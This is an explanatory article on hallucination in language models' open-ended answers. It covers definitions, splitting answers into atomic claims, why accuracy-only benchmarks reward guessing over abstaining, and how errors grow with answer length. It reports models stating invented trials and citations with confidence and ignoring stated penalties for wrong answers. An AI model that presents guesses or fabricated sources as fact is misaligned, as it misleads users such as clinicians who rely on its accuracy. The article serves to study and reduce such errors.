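# Hallucination in open-ended answers from language models, and the work of checking them

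## What hallucination and open-ended questions are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for facts. Much of what the chatbots say is right, but some of it is false and written just as fluently and confidently. These false statements are commonly called hallucinations. *Why language models hallucinate*, a post by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

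In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The Production Guild of Great Britain uses those initials. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

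The word "plausible" matters in the definition because nonsense is easy to spot, whereas a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph looks exactly like a right one, so somebody has to check it. Checking a one-line answer is quick, but checking a long overview can take hours and often requires someone who knows the subject.

### Contradicting a text and contradicting the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation with no relation to the source sentence. Researchers who studied automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. As models became more capable, the term also came to cover false statements about the world.

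The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt with the line "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by the question of where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies factual questions might call it correct. They propose settling three things before judging any answer: which reference counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

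*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, sorts hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, the text the user supplied. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Although the Games did take place in Paris, the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, the text from which it learned. For example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Intrinsic hallucinations are generally easier to catch because the answer can be checked against the input, while the evidence needed to check for an extrinsic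 one could be anywhere.

Bang and colleagues define hallucination narrowly. If a model repeats an error from its training data, they call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) count any statement that conflicts with established world knowledge or the supplied text, including errors that come from wrong training data, which get their own category. The narrow definition makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what went wrong inside the model, but it is of little use to someone reading the answer, who cannot inspect the training data. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that even researchers find it hard to apply. For checking, a broader definition works better, in which a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support.

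*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for marking an answer as hallucinated. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual correctness rule, it is hallucinated if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the faithfulness rule only. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, uses the term "grounding violation" when a system answers without support from its documents, whether or not the answer is correct.

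The right rule depends on the task. A doctor who wants a summary of one guideline needs faithfulness, because adding a true fact from elsewhere would misreport the guideline. In an overview of a whole field, adding true facts from other sources does no harm. Published work does not agree on a rule. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources but did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

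### Errors of other kinds

Fan and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from reasoning errors, such as 1+1=3. A model makes a reasoning error if it has the right dose per kilogram and the right body weight but multiplies them incorrectly. Fixing it requires redoing the calculation rather than searching for sources.

Outdated facts are harder to classify. Training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that they also contain errors and outdated information. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, which was correct until Paris hosted the Games in 2024. They do not count this answer as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A specialist checking a treatment overview against this year's guideline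 must still mark an outdated recommendation as wrong, but giving the model the current guideline may be enough to correct it.

Checking the statements in an answer will not reveal what the answer leaves out. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) includes a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate. The biography covers how Mary lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she got it back and became queen.

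### What makes a question open-ended

An open-ended question has no single short answer, so the content and length are left to the model. Bang and colleagues test models on short-answer questions such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" and on open-ended ones that call for an essay, such as "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion."

The contrast is clearer within a single subject, such as gout. This painful arthritis comes from uric acid crystals in the joints, and doctors treat it partly by lowering the uric acid in the blood. Suppose that the Ruritanian Society of Rheumatology, an invented body, published a gout guideline in 2021 with a target of less than 6 milligrams of uric acid per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

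A multiple-choice item could read: "Which target does the Ruritanian guideline set: below 4, below 5, below 6 or below 7 mg/dL?" The model picks one of the four options and cannot add anything. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

Without the options, the item becomes the short factual question "What uric acid target does the Ruritanian guideline set?" The model could answer with any number or say that it does not know. The correct answer is still fixed, so a checker compares one figure with one line of the guideline.

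By contrast, the request "Give me an overview of how to treat gout under current guidelines, with sources" is open-ended. The model has to choose which countries' guidelines and which drugs to include, whether to give doses, what to advise for patients with kidney disease, which trials to cite, how firmly to put each recommendation and when to stop. The uric acid target may not appear. Two good overviews could have few statements in common, so there is no answer key. If the model has no reliable information on a detail, it can omit the detail or guess, and the answer will look complete either way. Fan and colleagues built their benchmark from questions of this kind. One is a request for a discussion of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment "according to authoritative guidelines", with mechanisms, typical targets and examples.

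### Splitting an answer into claims

A single verdict on a whole overview tells the reader very little. Kalai and colleagues remark that hallucination is hard to define and measure in answers that contain several vague claims. The usual solution is to split the answer into parts, but sentences are still too large a unit. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They therefore use atomic claims, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information.

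Several papers propose where the splitting should stop. In *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, a claim is atomic when it contains no smaller factual units with distinct truth values. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives more practical instructions, which are to split a sentence wherever one part could have support and the other lack it, and to keep dates, quantities and negations in place. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) excludes subjective opinions because nobody can verify them.

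Here are two sentences from an invented answer to the gout question:

> The Ruritanian Society of Rheumatology's 2021 guideline recommends allopurinol as the first drug for lowering uric acid, at a starting dose of 100 mg a day. It advises raising the dose every two weeks until uric acid falls below 6 mg/dL, a target that a 2019 trial by Harlan and Weiss confirmed.

They come apart into six claims. Suppose a checker looks up each of them, with these results:

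| Atomic claim | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| The society published a gout guideline in 2021 | Supported |
| The guideline makes allopurinol the first drug for lowering uric acid | Supported |
| The starting dose in the guideline is 100 mg a day | Supported |
| The guideline has doctors raise the dose every two weeks | The guideline has four weeks |
| The target in the guideline is below 6 mg/dL | Supported |
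| A 2019 trial by Harlan and Weiss confirmed the target | No such trial exists |

Factual precision, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Here it is 4/6, or 67%. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong interval between doses lowers the score no more than a wrong publication year. Omissions do not affect the score, which would stay at 67% even if the answer left out an anti-inflammatory drug that the guideline calls for in the first months. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody can dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, and that the evidence does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for their test case, biographies checked against Wikipedia, but less well in medicine, where two societies can recommend different things.

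The claim about two weeks is a content-grounding failure because the cited source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. The claim about Harlan and Weiss is a reference failure, in which the cited source does not exist or the answer identifies it wrongly. Fan and colleagues distinguish these two failures and count a claim as a hallucination if it has either one. They apply both strictly. A wrong year in a citation is a reference failure, and a source that only partly supports the claim is a content-grounding failure. They give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper is real and correctly cited, but according to the paper, the answers must not change over time, so a person who only confirms that the paper exists will miss the error.

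A statement may still be true when the citation next to it is wrong or fabricated. For example, the guideline gives the target of 6 mg/dL whether or not the cited trial exists. For this reason, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats fabricated citations as a separate failure.

The model could also have written that it could not confirm how often to raise the dose. Fan and colleagues do not count such an abstention as a hallucination. Four of the five remaining claims would then be supported, raising factual precision to 80%.

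These percentages depend on how the answer is split into claims. The last claim in the table could become two, that Harlan and Weiss ran a trial in 2019 and that the trial confirmed the target. Both would fail, and precision would drop to 4/7, or 57%, with no change in the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, doubt that splitting has a natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" gives one claim for each state, but it could be split further until "California exists" is a claim too. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. Two precision figures are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims. Software can split answers faithfully, though. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty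 Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 were unclear without the surrounding text.

### An overview with 60 claims

A full answer makes many more claims than the two sentences do. In an invented example that later calculations reuse, a rheumatologist asks a chatbot for an overview of treatment guidelines for gout and receives 60 atomic claims with 20 citations. Writing the overview by hand would have taken the rheumatologist four hours. Sixty claims is realistic, since the biographies that GPT-4 wrote for Min and colleagues in 2023 averaged about 61 facts each.

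Checking the overview means finding each claim in the text, finding evidence on it, and judging whether the two match.

Finding the claims in an answer is hard. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract the claims from ten answers, both missed three valid claims that software found, and one or the other missed four more. Some claims are only implied. "Start at 100 mg a day" implies that the dose suits every patient. A rheumatologist will notice this claim because some patients have weak kidneys, but a layperson will overlook it. Extracting a claim can also change its meaning by removing context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker who sees only the extracted claim may find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and mark a true statement as false.

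A specialist looking for evidence knows which societies publish guidelines, which edition is current and roughly where the dosing table is. Someone without that knowledge starts with a web search. Search results often show only snippets of a page, and Fan and colleagues warn that the passage that settles a claim may be in a table or footnote outside the snippet.

The checker then compares the claim with the evidence. *EvoTrustRAG* allows three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is not enough to decide. The difficult cases are near misses. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinated passages, lists several kinds that detectors overlook, including added details, changes in strength or scope, and plausible content attributed to the wrong source. If the guideline has "doctors may consider" a drug and the overview has "doctors should use" it, the claim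 is wrong even though it names the right drug. A rheumatologist will probably notice, but an outsider first has to learn that the two phrases mark recommendations of different strength. The two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking just over 120 claims in their ten answers, because they had to understand the academic papers before they could judge whether the claims matched them.

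## Why models guess when they do not know

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model would invent a trial by Harlan and Weiss instead of leaving it out. They published it as an OpenAI preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers they want. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements under certain conditions, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They also argue that false statements survive post-training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

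### From writing to judging

The proof links writing to a simpler task, which is to look at a finished text and answer yes or no to the question "Is this valid?" It has four steps:

1. Take all the plausible texts that the model could produce and divide them into valid texts and errors. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Build a test for telling them apart. Half of its items come from the training text, which is valid by assumption. The other half are errors picked at random.
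3. Use the model as a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. A language model gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, the classifier's answer is "valid", and otherwise it is "error".
4. Count how often the classifier is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's own error rate, meaning the share of its texts that are errors, has this lower bound:

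> model's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. If the classifier accepts an error, that error's weight in the test is half the cut-off, while the model writes it with a probability above the cut-off. Valid texts that the classifier rejects lie below the cut-off. The model gives texts below the cut-off roughly as much total probability as the training text does, but valid texts can account for only a little of it, so the rest goes to errors.

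That last step depends on δ, which measures calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated in a basic sense if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Similarly, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the share of training text in that group. Pretraining keeps δ small because it aims to improve the model's predictions, and if the model gave the group too much probability, scaling that probability down would improve them.

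If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a question about the date has 364 wrong answers, ignoring leap years, and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Assume that a fully informed writer would always give the date. A base model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the classifier is wrong 50% of the time. With δ at zero, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

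A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows this, because δ would then be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. But such a model predicts the training text badly, so pretraining does not produce it.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it cannot infer one person's birthday from another's. To estimate how many facts like birthdays a base model lacks, Kalai and colleagues use Good-Turing estimation, a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new as the fraction of observations in the sample that occur exactly once.

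Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 are about people whose birthdays appear more than once, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text would be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A calibrated base model states birthdays for such people as often as real text does, but it has to guess them, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. About 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false. Most of these errors will be about people whose birthdays were missing, not those whose birthdays appeared once. The model may well have memorized the birthdays that appeared once, and the estimate uses them only to work out how often missing birthdays would come up.

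The exact theorem is weaker than this rule of thumb. For birthdays, with N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4 and the bound is useless. With 100 million examples, the term shrinks to 0.015, and a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% if δ is zero. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and independent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, gave an earlier form of the result that did not cover questions or abstentions. The new version covers both, and it shows that adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the errors.

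Base models should therefore do worst on niche facts, which appear rarely in training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. In the gout overview, a uric acid target that hundreds of web pages repeat is more likely to be correct than the dosing interval from a minor society's guideline.

Invented references do not fit this pattern. Publications appear on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few of them should be singletons, yet models are notorious for fabricating references. A rheumatologist checking the overview's 20 citations therefore still needs to check those to famous papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models fabricate references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They put letter-counting errors in the same category. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it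 answered 2 or 3 each time, probably because models process text in chunks longer than single letters.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training removes many of these errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, the rest persist because most benchmarks score models like students taking an exam without negative marking, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scoring, a guess never does worse than an abstention. A model that guesses an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while a model that abstains earns nothing. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

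Scoring models only by accuracy can favor guessing over abstaining, as two OpenAI models show on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, o4-mini averages −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05.

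A grader can set the penalty for errors so that answering scores better than abstaining, on average, only when the model's confidence is above a chosen threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The OpenAI preprint mistakenly gives it as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects this.) For a model that is 60% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

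| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but graders usually apply the penalties afterwards, so the model can't take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluation, in which the question includes the scoring rule. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that there was no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% of answers right against 20.2%.

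They also ran SimpleQA's 4,326 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When no scoring rule was stated, the safeguard cut errors but lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would count against it on a leaderboard. When the rule was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

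With one exception, the four models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Models adjusted even less in other tests. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, penalties of up to 100 points per error. At 100 points, a model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost everything, even on very hard exam questions, and telling them to decide whether to answer based on their own confidence made almost no difference.

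Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of the prompt's wording. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. In eight further models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the rate changed by at most 4.8 points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the stated threshold.

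Moon did not test the largest commercial models, so the results do not contradict the adjustment that Kalai and colleagues saw in the four they tested. Prompt wording can also affect whether larger models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, but it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them got the model to abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

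### What a user gains by stating the penalty

Anyone can add a scoring rule to a question. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach for models that users can prompt but not retrain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a rule for mathematics problems that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer.

The best evidence that stating the scoring rule helps comes from the four models in the *Nature* paper. With a one-point penalty for each error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. These are modest gains on short questions. The exact penalty probably matters less than naming an acceptable way to abstain, but that can also make models abstain too often. With the "I abstain" line, Moon's 12 small models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions,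 although they got 35% to 61% right when they had to answer.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence in each answer, then apply the cut-off themselves. Wang and colleagues tried this on the hardest questions, at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, but stayed below zero because too many of the answers it stated very high confidence in were wrong.

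Training may eventually make models follow a threshold more closely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out to train a single model to follow any threshold the user chooses. Moon tried a simpler method on a model with 7 billion parameters, with poor results. The trained model answered more questions at the stricter threshold of 0.5 (31%) than at 0.3 (17%). At 0.75, adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered from 1% to more than 93%.

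For the gout overview, the rheumatologist could write: "If you are less than 75% sure of a dose, an interval or a citation, write 'not confirmed' in its place. A right detail gains one point and a wrong one loses three." This is easy to try, and each "not confirmed" marks a detail to check first. But all of these experiments used questions with one correct answer, so they do not show how well the instruction works in an overview. The rheumatologist still needs to check the details that the model does state.

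### What the theory proves and what it suggests

The lower bounds apply to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. Post-training can break the calibration. In the GPT-4 plots that the OpenAI preprint reproduces, the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matches its accuracy, but the post-trained model's does not. The bounds therefore do not set a minimum error rate for ChatGPT or any other assistant.

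Hallucination is not inevitable, although some researchers have claimed it is. The preprint's counterexample is a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its usefulness is limited. OpenAI does rule out perfect accuracy, since some questions have no available answer. Even with web search, accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

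Mathematically, guessing maximizes an accuracy score. It is plausible that accuracy scores are the reason today's assistants hallucinate, but the evidence for this is weaker. Kalai and colleagues showed that such scores penalize abstaining, which is a useful safeguard, but they did not compare a model trained for accuracy with one trained under penalties for wrong answers. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers, and that a scheme with only right, wrong and abstain has no category for a hedge such as "I would guess".

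That scheme fits long answers especially badly. A short question requires one decision, to answer or to abstain, while an overview requires a decision about every detail, and the request mentions none of them. The theory can count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but the resulting advice is absurd. Suppose the model is 95% sure of each of 50 claims in the gout overview and 60% sure of each of the other ten. If the claims are independent, even the 50 safer ones have only an 8% chance of all being right, so a model applying a 75% threshold to the whole answer would write nothing.

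The same threshold works sensibly when applied to each claim separately. At a penalty of 3, the 50 safer claims add 40 points on average and the ten doubtful ones subtract 6, so the model should drop the ten or mark them as unconfirmed. Scoring like this would need a grader who checks every claim. WildBench, which uses real user requests, instead grades whole responses, and it lists both missing key information and hallucinations as examples of flaws in a "fair" response. A model that leaves out a doubtful dose may therefore be marked down as much as one that invents it.

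### Errors on facts the model knows

A model can also go wrong when it has the information it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues argue that a strong association from the training text can override the details of a question. In one of their examples, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to get there too.

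In the main test, models read a description that fit two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them, and had to choose between the two names. Separate questions covered the relevant facts on their own. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, with web search off, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered the separate questions correctly. On 500 everyday problems like the car wash problem, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

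Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which the more common association overrides the less common one. It is less convincing than the experiments because it assumes that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two. The experiments do not refute the theorems of Kalai and colleagues, which concern base models and allow for causes other than missing facts. But they do show a limit to what abstention can achieve, since a stated penalty for errors should not make a model abstain when it is confident in the wrong association. In the gout overview, for example, a model could attribute a common guideline's four-week interval to a less common guideline that sets a different one, even if it would give the right interval when asked about the less common guideline alone.

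## Why long and detailed answers contain more errors, and how to ask for less

A long answer has more chances to be wrong than a short one, even if each of its claims is just as reliable. Suppose an answer makes n claims and each is wrong with probability p. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n, so:

> chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of claims that are wrong (p) | 10 claims | 20 claims | 60 claims | Average number of errors in 60 claims |
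|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 70% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% | 3 |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99.8% | 6 |

The 60-claim gout overview therefore has a 70% chance of containing an error if p is 2%, and a 95% chance if p is 5%. For the overview to have an even chance of containing no errors, the model must get no more than about one claim in 87 wrong.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in another. In practice, errors cluster. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 100 questions from LongFact, a benchmark that calls for detailed answers. The answers averaged 22.6 claims, and 89.9% of the claims were correct. If errors were independent, about 9% of answers of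 that length would have no errors, but 38% had none. The other 62% averaged between three and four errors each.

Clustering does not change the average number of errors, so at p = 5% the rheumatologist should still expect about three in 60 claims. But when errors cluster, one confirmed error is a reason to check the rest of the answer more closely.

### The error rate rises with length

The formula also treats p as fixed, but p tends to rise as answers get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. An automated checker split each answer into atomic claims and compared each one with a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support the claim, the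 checker ran one Google search.

Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, so the share of wrong claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. In the other descriptions, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500, so the share of wrong claims rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. If a claim takes about eight words, a 100-word biography has 12 claims and 0.7 errors on average, while a 500-word one has 60 claims and almost six errors. If the first 12 claims are equally accurate in both, about one in ten of the 48 extra claims is wrong.

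The checker disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 11% of 786 claims, which is more than the whole drop in accuracy between shorter and longer answers. Its mistakes may account for some of that drop, because longer answers probably contain more obscure details, which one Wikipedia page and one search are more likely to miss.

### Why the extra claims are worse

Zhao and colleagues used the biographies to test three possible explanations.

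One possible reason long answers contain more errors is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. Researchers tested this on biographies by marking every claim as supported or unsupported and measuring how well each mark predicted the marks after it. The correlation was only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. They also falsified the first sentence of each biography, such as by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Precision across all the text after the first sentence was slightly higher with the false sentence (91.2%) than with the original (90.8%). But little else in a biography depends on a birth date, and an overview that begins with the wrong edition of a guideline could go wrong in many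 more places.

Another possible explanation is long context. A model may become less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer. To test this, the researchers asked for a section on the person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They varied the length of the first section and checked only the second. When the section on early life grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section was about personal life, precision rose slightly.

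The remaining explanation is facts exhaustion, in which a model runs out of facts it can state reliably about a topic and fills the remaining length with less certain details. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split evenly between two. They pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Precision for early life and career was 86.0% when each topic had its own 400-word answer and 88.3% when the two shared one. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Across all topic pairs, the gap was between 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points.

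Facts exhaustion is the best of the three explanations because the answers in this last test were equally long and covered the same topics, but differed in how much the model had to say about each topic. The evidence is indirect because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect what GPT-4o has stored, and it comes from a single model that is now old.

One of the paper's examples also fits the explanation poorly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as a chief justice to 2009. The 100-word version says he held that post from February 2010, so the model had a better date available.

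In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for five facts about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, both one at a time and all five in a single question. Nearly all the models were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The question specified every fact, so the models did not have to search for things to say. Some of the drop could come from the fifth fact being more obscure than the first.

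Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that after three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time, compared with a baseline of 45%. They take this as a sign that errors compound, which seems to contradict the weak propagation in GPT-4o. But half of their topics were obscure, and a model that has missed three facts about an obscure topic would probably miss the fourth anyway. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring correlations between claims within the same answer.

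### Length in newer models

Studies from 2026 support a link between length and errors, but they measure different things. *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models that interpret chest X-rays, reports that hallucinated answers were consistently longer than clean ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, a randomly chosen hallucinated answer was longer than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. Across all the models, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 35% in the second-shortest fifth to 97% in the longest. For narrow questions, where all the answers were short, length did not help identify errors. These figures count whole answers, and a longer answer has more chances to contain at least one error, so much of the pattern could appear even if the chance of error in each claim, p, stayed the same.

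*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) provides better evidence that padding introduces errors. In that study, models rewrote doctors' messages to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original message was under 200 characters, the rewrite contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts, depending on the model, and many of the additions had no basis. The Mistral model's precision was 88% on long messages and 65% on short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to short messages, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95%, so expanding a text does not have to make it less accurate.

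Asking for more thorough research can also make a report less accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested AI agents that search the web and write cited reports. As the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed a fact check fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only clicked on them would not notice the decline. The problem here is how much the agents read rather than how much they write, so the result does not contradict the finding that long context was harmless for GPT-4o, whose context held only a few hundred words of its own text.

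### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. This helps them with mathematics and programming, but early reasoning models were worse than similar non-reasoning models at long factual answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two such pairs on six benchmarks. Average precision was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 55.0% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. It was 38.3% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 51.4% for the non-reasoning Qwen-2.5-32B.

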